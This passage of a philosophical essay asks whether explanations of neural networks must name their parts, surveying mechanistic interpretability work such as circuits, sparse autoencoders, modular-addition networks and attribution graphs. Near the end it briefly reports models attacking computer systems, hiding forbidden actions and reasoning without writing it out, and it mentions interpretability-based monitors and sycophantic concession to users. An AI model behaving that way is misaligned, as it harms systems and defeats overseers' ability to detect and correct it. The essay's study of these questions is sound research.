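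Block's table would pass such tests by construction, but GPT-4 isn't a lookup table, since it handles prompts that nobody scripted. Grzankowski agrees that language models are flexible but doubts that flexibility is enough for a mind. He borrows a story from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to reply in their place, without connecting the word "coconut" to coconuts. Grzankowski follows Dretske in holding that a mind has internal states that stand for things, and uses those states because of what they stand for. He recommends looking inside a model to find out whether it has such states.

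Grzankowski discusses two studies that looked inside a network. The first examined GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 117 million weights. Given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to somebody, the model correctly supplies "Mary" as the next word. Researchers traced this to attention heads that find the names, suppress any that has occurred twice and output the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it has nothing to do with what giving is or with the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. The second study examined Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a pattern resembling the board in its activations, and when they altered a square in that pattern, the predicted moves changed to match. Grzankowski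 thinks this is a real spark of intelligence, if the results hold up.

Like Block, Grzankowski asks what it takes to be intelligent, so one could accept everything he says and still think that black-box generalisations explain behaviour. But one of his examples is closer to the question of explanation. Two models decide on mortgage applications, and both reject every Hispanic American applicant. One relies on a financially irrelevant property that, by chance, all and only those applicants have. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Both banks should switch their models off, but Grzankowski thinks only the second model implements bigotry. An applicant who asks "Was I turned down because of my ethnicity?" seems to be asking for an explanation, and a record of the decisions can't supply it.

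### Studying networks like organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are better studied the way biologists study organisms than the way engineers study machines. They want to know a network's functional organisation, or how its relevant components work together to produce its behaviour. Many existing tools for explaining AI don't try to discover this. LIME, for example, estimates which features of an input mattered most for a particular classification. This helps someone check one decision but doesn't show how the network turns inputs into outputs.

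Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect this, according to Kästner and Crook, and highlighting the label as important wouldn't explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. A tester could have found the same trick by chance, but someone who knew about those neurons would have known to try it. Knowing about them matters if a similar model is scanning luggage for weapons, because nobody can test every image.

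Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), describes three steps of mechanistic explanation, all familiar from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a system into parts, or its behaviour into simpler tasks. Localisation matches the tasks to the parts that carry them out. Recomposition, which Rabiza treats as optional, puts the parts back together in a working model to test whether they produce the behaviour.

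Both papers illustrate the procedure with a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections backwards from a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves, and found a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one task. The circuit's early neurons respond to simple edge-like patterns, the next ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. To check that the neurons weren't just responding to a few familiar curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different fills and colours.

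Finally, one of them set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their description of the circuit. The handmade circuit responded to test images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. They seem right, because someone who had misunderstood how the circuit worked would have had to be very lucky to build another that behaved the same way.

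However, the circuit involves only about 50,000 of the network's five to six million weights, so the researchers had explained around one per cent of it. Rabiza warns that success on this scale doesn't guarantee success with a large network, where each component's behaviour may depend so heavily on the others that studying it separately reveals little. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't need to examine weights one at a time, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. They also point out that people who study artificial networks can know all the connections and repeat any experiment exactly, while neuroscientists have struggled with brains for decades without being able to do either.

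A strict mechanist might object that an artificial network isn't a mechanism, because its "neurons" are usually numbers in a matrix and the same network can run on quite different chips. Rabiza answers that the parts of a mechanism can be defined by what they do, with the physical details left open. This answer draws on Piccinini and Craver's claim that functional analyses are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms. It seems good enough for most purposes, since someone who wants to know why a network detects curves rarely cares which chip it is running on.

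### What counts as mechanistic interpretability

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "model-level" if it concerns the network itself rather than the larger system around it, such as the software that picks each token or the tools that a chatbot can use. In "model-level predicate", the term instead contrasts the whole model with its parts. An explanation can fit either sense without fitting the other. Chen and colleagues' account of the attention heads behind the answer "hydrogen" is model-level in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, although it is all about parts. Yang and colleagues' concession rates use model-level predicates, but they describe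 how chatbots behave over several turns of conversation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class as the behaviour of a system.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which then knocked a pen off the desk, the explanation describes a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because the aether doesn't exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real things but gives no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law, and would become causal-mechanistic only if it added that the atoms vibrate harder when heated and so move further apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Woodward here, but requiring every step goes well beyond his account, which a drug trial can satisfy without showing how the drug works.

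Falsifiable explanations, as they put it in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), yield testable predictions.

None of this shows that an explanation has to be mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are defining one kind of research, not ranking it above others. Their idea of explanatory faithfulness supports the mechanist's case more strongly. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the network's activations at every layer. A theory that treats Block's machine as a thoughtful person would be behaviourally faithful but would fail to match what happens inside the machine.

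### Knowing all the weights

Requiring an explanation to name a network's parts raises a problem, because anyone with a copy of the network can already list them all. They can look up every weight, record every activation and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a full record of the computation for an input x and output y is a formal proof that the network f gives f(x) = y, and they call this the straightforward explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would contain about 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token.

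Such a record fully meets the mapping requirement because every number in it matches something the network computed, and every dependency matches a real step in the computation. It also seems to meet all four parts of the definition. But someone who read the whole record for the helium question would still not know why the model said "hydrogen".

A mechanist could insist that the record does explain the answer, even if people can't understand it. That is consistent, but it makes explanation much less valuable. If a regulator asked why a model had refused someone a loan, a hard drive full of multiplications would not answer the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the straightforward explanation is not usually a good one. Naming parts is therefore not enough, and the mechanist has to say which parts an explanation should name.

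*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows how hard it can be to find the parts an explanation should name. Jonas and Kording studied the processor from an old Atari games console as if it were a brain. Another team had already used microscope photographs to work out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, and had built a simulator that gave the voltage on every wire while the chip ran a video game. No neuroscientist has anything like this for an animal. Engineers already knew how the processor worked, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead to the right answer.

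The methods found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. For example, the researchers disabled transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one game from running. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits. If only Donkey Kong stopped running, it happened to need a job that the other games didn't, so it would be wrong to call the disabled part a "Donkey Kong transistor".

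This result undermines the idea that a part must be the right one to name because removing it changes the behaviour. The weights that Shapira and colleagues set to zero illustrate the same danger, since they mattered for accepting good corrections as well as for sycophancy. The result doesn't count against decomposition as such. The processor has an excellent decomposition into registers, an adder, an instruction decoder and so on, and engineers understand the chip in terms of these parts.

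### What makes a part the right part?

Craver has proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor would probably pass this test, because disabling it stops the game and starting the game affects what the transistor does. The test can show that a part is involved in a behaviour, but not what the part contributes.

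A more demanding standard applies to parts that are supposed to represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the network uses the information, and the pattern can misrepresent. Researchers can test the last condition by copying the pattern into the network while it processes an input that lacks the property, then checking whether the network behaves as though the property were there. The transistor fails this test, because forcing it on during Space Invaders wouldn't make the console behave as though it were running Donkey Kong. The board pattern in Othello-GPT does much better, because editing a square made the network predict moves for the edited board instead of the real one.

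Rebuilding the system, where it is possible, is an even better check. An engineer can use a correct description of an adder to make another one out of different materials, but couldn't rebuild anything knowing only that a certain transistor is for Donkey Kong. The handmade curve circuit is persuasive because it was rebuilt from a description in the same way.

Which parts are worth naming also depends on the question. Rabiza observes that mechanistic explanations stop at whatever level suits the people asking, so a developer looking for a bug may need details that would confuse a customer. The parts are still real. A mechanic and a metallurgist can describe the same engine differently and both be right. But a mechanist can't call an explanation defective just because it leaves out some level of detail.

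The most general answer is that the right parts allow a short description that is still accurate. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures how complex E is. A full record of a network's computation predicts the data with certainty, so the first term is zero, the highest value it can have. But the record includes billions of weights, so k(E) is enormous. A good decomposition would sacrifice a little accuracy and become vastly simpler, much as "edges make lines and lines make curves" replaces 50,000 numbers.

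This is probably the best account of what is wrong with the list of weights, but it weakens the mechanist's case because nothing in the formula refers to parts. A short theory of when models give in to users could also score well on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give parts a role by requiring explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation must match the activations at each layer as well as the final output. (Even then, more than one explanation may come out best, since they report that two teams gave incompatible mechanistic explanations of the same model.) If the goal is to explain what happens inside the network, a theory that ignores the inside will fail. But someone who only wants to know why models concede more often on harder puzzles hasn't yet been given a reason to care about the activations at each layer.

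## How far have neural networks been taken apart?

Researchers have taken a few very small networks apart almost completely. One of the best known is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, that does nothing but add two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In addition modulo 113, the count goes back to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts over after 12, so 50 + 70 makes 7. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

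### Adding with circles

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, with the number a at coordinates (cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113)), so that consecutive numbers sit k/113 of a turn apart. It uses five such circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

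The attention heads and neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b on each circle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the position of a + b on every circle. Finally, for each possible answer c, the output weights compute a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and each αₖ is a fixed weight. The network's answer is the c with the highest score.

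A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. No wrong answer can do this, because 113 is prime. But a single cosine would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 50 + 70, using only the k = 14 circle, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and 15 scores 0.998, because the eight steps from 7 to 15 go almost exactly once around that circle. On the k = 35 circle, eight steps end nearly opposite where they started, so 15 scores −0.99. With all five cosines weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

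The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. But a formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, deleting parts of the computation to see what changed. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%, which suggests that those others contributed mostly noise.

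The researchers also looked at the neurons, where the theory identifies ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than random guessing. In another test, replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas didn't change the network's accuracy.

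This decomposition also explained grokking, a delayed jump in performance. The network memorised its training sums early but kept failing on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it fairly suddenly learned to do them all. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming since around pass 1,400. A record of right and wrong answers would have missed this, because performance on unseen sums stayed poor while the circles formed. The jump came when the network shed what it had memorised. However, the researchers had to take the finished network apart to learn which frequencies to track, and they say they still have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

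### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them do it differently from Nanda's. A standard transformer added angles, as Nanda's had, a procedure they call the Clock. Another network had constant attention, so it couldn't use its attention heads for the multiplication that the Clock requires. It also put the numbers on circles, but then it took the midpoint between the two inputs.

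An ordinary clock face shows why that works. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the sum. These lines cut the face into slices, and Zhong and colleagues named the procedure the Pizza. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot tell sums apart when the two inputs are directly opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The Pizza's score for each circle therefore includes an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides.

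When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. So two networks can both learn to add but do it differently, and experiments can establish which method each one uses. This is a more realistic version of Block's point about the lookup table. The two networks would be hard to tell apart from their final answers alone, but their scores would reveal that one becomes less confident when its inputs are far apart.

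Whether the two networks work differently also depends on how closely they are compared. Both place numbers on circles and combine several circles to correct the errors that each would produce alone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the different solutions that networks learn as versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

### How researchers choose parts in a language model

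Nanda and colleagues had a big advantage because sines and cosines are easy to recognise. A language model's activations contain nothing so familiar, so researchers have developed procedures for choosing the parts.

The most popular has been the sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the mathematics. From the activations x at one place in the model, the autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers f(x), most of them zero, and uses that list to build an approximation x̂:

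f(x) = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The function σ turns off entries that would be negative or too weak. Each entry has its own direction in the space of activations, stored in W_d, and the rebuilt x̂ is a sum of the directions that are switched on. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)),

where the first term is the error in rebuilding x, S penalises having many entries on at once, and λ sets how much that matters. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages that switch on a given entry and gives it a name, such as "Einstein". The length of the list and the value of λ are up to the experimenter.

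Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a dictionary of features doesn't show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the output of the model's neurons from their input, using a sparse set of features. They then used these features in place of the neurons.

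The researchers worked on one prompt at a time. They fixed the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model and added correction terms for the stand-in's errors, which made each feature's direct effect on later features easy to calculate. Most of the effects were tiny, so the software deleted them, leaving a graph that ran from the prompt to the answer. The researchers grouped similar features by hand to make the graph readable. Then they suppressed or boosted some of the features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

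For a prompt requesting the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". Swapping in features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, "rabbit", became active before it started the second line, and suppressing them made it end the line with a different rhyme. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it said it had carried the one, so a theory based on the model's descriptions of itself would have been wrong about how it added.

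But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They also chose the prompts themselves, so the share could be quite different across everything people ask Claude. Even a successful graph can't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. That would be a serious omission in the hydrogen case, since Chen and colleagues found that attention heads carried the user's opinion to the place where the model chose its answer.

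Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, not the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and search for a set of component lists that satisfies three demands:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible to handle any one input.
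3. Each component is as simple as possible.

The first demand appeals to a mechanist because the components together are the network, not an approximation of it. But it doesn't settle which components to use, since there are endlessly many ways to split a list of numbers into a sum. The other two demands determine that choice, and the experimenter has to decide how to trade one off against the other. The method first succeeded on toy networks, where it recovered parts the researchers already knew.

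### The size and the seed

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical units", their term for a unique and complete set of units that can't be split into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries.

First they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilt the activations better, the new entry had supplied something missing. If it rebuilt them worse, the entry duplicated something already there. They found many entries of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

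The entries in large dictionaries weren't basic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it broke "Einstein" down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The training penalty on active entries helps to explain why. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by switching on two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so it can describe the same square by switching on only "blue square". The penalty favours the nine combinations, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

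Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had about 32,000 entries and used the same text in the same order, differing only in the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. They paired up the entries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

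Both runs used the same model, so the differences must come from the tool. Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings, which suggests that any one dictionary misses features that another would have found. If there is a fixed list of true features and each dictionary catches some of them, training more dictionaries should eventually exhaust the list. Paulo and Belrose trained nine, and about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries still had no match in any of the other eight. A very long list could produce that result, but the tool doesn't appear to be converging on a single correct set of features.

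Dictionaries that use an older activation function agreed with each other more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of entries shared, though with smaller dictionaries. Longer training also increased agreement. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is discouraging because large models seem to need large dictionaries.

### One tiny network, 45,000 explanations

Circuits may be more reliable than dictionaries, because a circuit consists of the network's own neurons and connections. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

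Researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting from the algorithm didn't help. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched the network for places that behaved like each of two candidate algorithms' intermediate steps. Their test is based on causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a detailed causal model to have effects that match those of corresponding interventions on a simpler one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further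 experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

These numbers are a little less alarming than they look. The network has so few neurons that the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. A circuit that can compute exclusive-or by itself may not be the one the whole network relies on, so a stricter test might eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for whatever it leaves out. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, probably because it had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn a great many tasks, so its circuits might be less ambiguous. However, nobody checked every alternative for the modulo 113 network. Its decomposition is convincing because deleting ten directions ruined the network's performance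 and deleting everything else did no harm.

### Does it happen in language models?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons would work just as well.

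Yavuz used three smaller models and 20 riddles of the same type, which require two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and then to Paris. For each riddle that a model could solve, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the easier question of which country the tower is in. This made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

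All twelve neurons together changed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases, but far fewer were usually enough. In 17 of the 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could do it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. It is plausible, though, because many different changes can reverse a weak preference. In such cases, "these neurons made it answer France" may be true of several groups, and reporting only one as the circuit would be misleading.

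In another, more worrying experiment, Yavuz found twelve neurons in an even smaller model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. The model depended on that steady signal, much as the Atari games depended on their transistors, but there was no sign that the signal was specific to any capital. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

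Researchers disagree about how much rival circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. If that is typical, reporting any one of them still describes the computation correctly. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable changes in the analysis method led to circuits that were not interchangeable. In that case, two careful teams could study the same behaviour in the same model and reach different accounts of how it works, at least one of which would be wrong or badly incomplete.

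### Parts for a purpose

Williams and colleagues offer a pluralist reply, that the right parts to name depend on what one wants to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues similarly that neurons, feature directions and circuits describe a network's computation at different scales and in different forms, so researchers don't have to choose between them.

Pluralism of this kind accounts well for the results about dictionary size. "Scientist" is the right entry for checking whether a model is processing text about science, but "Einstein" may be better for explaining why it mentioned relativity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

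The pluralist reply is less helpful with the results about random seeds, because a purpose gives no grounds for choosing between explanations that serve it equally well. Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries were the same size and served the same purpose, yet more than half of their entries differed. Méloux and colleagues anticipated the pluralist reply. They fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, and still found tens of thousands of explanations.

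A pluralist could say that in such cases the choice doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions start from different basic quantities and predict exactly the same motions. That can satisfy an engineer who only wants to control a model. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks an explanation must name the parts that really produce the behaviour, because two incompatible lists of parts can't both be correct.

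A mechanist can still insist that the parts named in an explanation exist and do what they are said to do, and that someone has tested this with the right controls. An explanation's purpose can make a part worth mentioning, but it can't change what the part does. Whatever the purpose, Yavuz's capital-city neurons don't store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and the Clock formula is a bad account of the constant-attention network's scores. But it looks hard to maintain that there is one list of parts to be found, at least for language models.

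Giving that up weakens the case against theories of the whole model. Kaplan and Craver objected to the finger equation because its variables didn't correspond to any nerve or muscle. Nerves and muscles exist no matter who studies them, so corresponding to one means more than corresponding to an entry in a dictionary that would probably have been different with another random seed. Giving that up also casts doubt on one of the field's larger ambitions. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. That check would need a complete list, and a list that is merely useful for some purpose may not be complete.

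### Where practice stands

The two best-known industrial teams have both moved away from full decomposition. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now try to solve particular problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Nanda had already seen decomposition succeed when he led the work on modular addition.

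In November 2026 Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons did just one recognisable job. If this holds for the largest models, it would remove one source of arbitrariness, because a model's neurons don't change with the interpreter's random seed. But Yavuz also worked with neurons and still found separate groups that could produce the same change.

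Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that a complete account has been difficult to get. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models are doing at several levels of abstraction. Translating activations into ordinary text, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, has proved more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools like this, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

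Much of Lindsey's reasoning is about urgency, so it doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. The less a model writes down, the less anyone can learn from its output, so the team has more reason to look at activations, even though it no longer expects a full list of parts any time soon.

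## Can a theory explain a system without naming its parts?

People explain many things without mentioning their parts. An engineer can blame a burst tyre on the temperature of the air inside it, and an economist can blame a run of bank failures on interest rates. If such explanations are good, a theory about whole models might explain a chatbot's behaviour even though nobody has a complete list of the chatbot's parts. The philosophers who developed this idea were mostly writing about gases and human minds, so applying their arguments to neural networks extends them to a new case.

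### Squeezing a gas

The ideal gas law relates several properties of a whole body of gas:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and R a constant. Suppose a sealed cylinder holds gas at 100 kilopascals, about the pressure of the outside air, and someone pushes a piston in until the volume has halved. They push slowly enough for the heat to escape, so the temperature stays the same. Then nothing on the right-hand side has changed, and pV must equal what it did before:

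p₂ = p₁V₁/V₂ = 100 × V₁/(V₁/2) = 200 kilopascals

When a piston compresses a gas to half its volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles, and we can calculate this without mentioning molecules. Someone who knows about molecules can add that each one now has half as far to travel between the piston and the far end. It therefore hits the piston twice as often and just as hard, which doubles the force.

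Siegel and Craver (2023) argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that whether the law explains the doubling or only predicts it depends on what one wants explained. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law helps to explain why the balloon popped, because it relates the heating to the expansion that followed. But it doesn't help explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more exactly. Siegel and Craver call an explanation etiological if it cites earlier causes and constitutive if it describes the working parts. In the cylinder, citing the push explains etiologically why the pressure doubled, but a constitutive explanation of why halving the volume doubles the pressure has to describe the molecules.

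This is a significant concession because Craver is a leading mechanist who, with Kaplan, had denied that the finger equation explains anything. Siegel and Craver now say that the requirement to match variables to parts applies only to constitutive explanations. A mechanist who accepts this can agree that speeding up the metronome explains why someone's fingers switched. Siegel and Craver don't discuss chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to Yang and colleagues' results. The large amount of work needed to refute the user's claim can explain why a model gave in on a particular puzzle, but not why models give in more when refuting the user takes more work.

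Some mechanists would concede less. Wesley Salmon, who revived causal theories of explanation in the 1980s, denied that the gas law explains even a single event. He thought an unbroken chain of physical interactions had to connect a cause to its effect, and in a gas those interactions are between molecules.

### The same job in different materials

Defenders of explanation at the level of the whole usually want more than Siegel and Craver allow. Their classic argument, which underlies Fodor's view that the special sciences have their own kinds and laws, is based on multiple realisation, the idea that different physical arrangements can have the same property. For example, some mousetraps use a spring and others use glue. Suppose mousetraps catch more mice near food. Restating that generalisation in terms of springs and glue would produce a list of designs that couldn't be used to predict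 how a new design would work.

Jaegwon Kim argued the opposite, that generalisations about a psychological property should be unreliable if very different arrangements can realise it. He compared such properties to jade. As Rumana (2025) explains in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and resist deformation in similar ways but have different causal powers. Tests on jadeite therefore give little reason to expect the same results from nephrite.

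Kim's worry seems right about some properties and wrong about others, and experiments are needed to find out which. Hydrogen and nitrogen are different substances, but both follow the gas law closely at ordinary pressures. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested conceded more on the harder puzzles, so the generalisation has held across models from several developers. But all eight are language models trained on human writing. Like eight samples of jadeite, they may be too similar to support Fodor's argument.

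### Gliders

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern in data is real rather than subjective if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. The description can get a few items wrong.

One of his examples is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At every step, a square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it was if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. These rules determine everything that happens. Five squares turned on in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without applying the rules, that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way. The glider also has no lasting parts, since within eight steps it has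 left all five of its original squares.

Dennett thought that beliefs are real in roughly the sense that we can find them by treating someone as a sensible agent with beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance, and seeing how well that predicts what they do. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, is unimpressed by such predictive success, because Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted a great deal while wrongly placing the Earth at the centre of the universe.

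Even a pattern that is certainly real doesn't explain everything about itself. The arrival of a glider explains why a distant square turned on, but explaining why gliders move at all requires the rules for squares.

### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

Cummins offers a different way to explain without naming parts. He doesn't think laws can do it, at least in psychology, because a psychological law only describes what happens. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a mouth form one consonant while a recording plays another tend to hear something like the one the mouth seems to make. Citing the effect wouldn't explain why a particular person misheard, because the effect is simply that people mishear in this way. Cummins also points out that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries without understanding them, and that Newton's explanation didn't improve the predictions.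 Conversely, we understand why a falling leaf swirls but can't predict its path.

Defenders of whole-model theories therefore can't simply cite Cummins for support, although philosophers often cite him to argue that psychology is independent of neuroscience.

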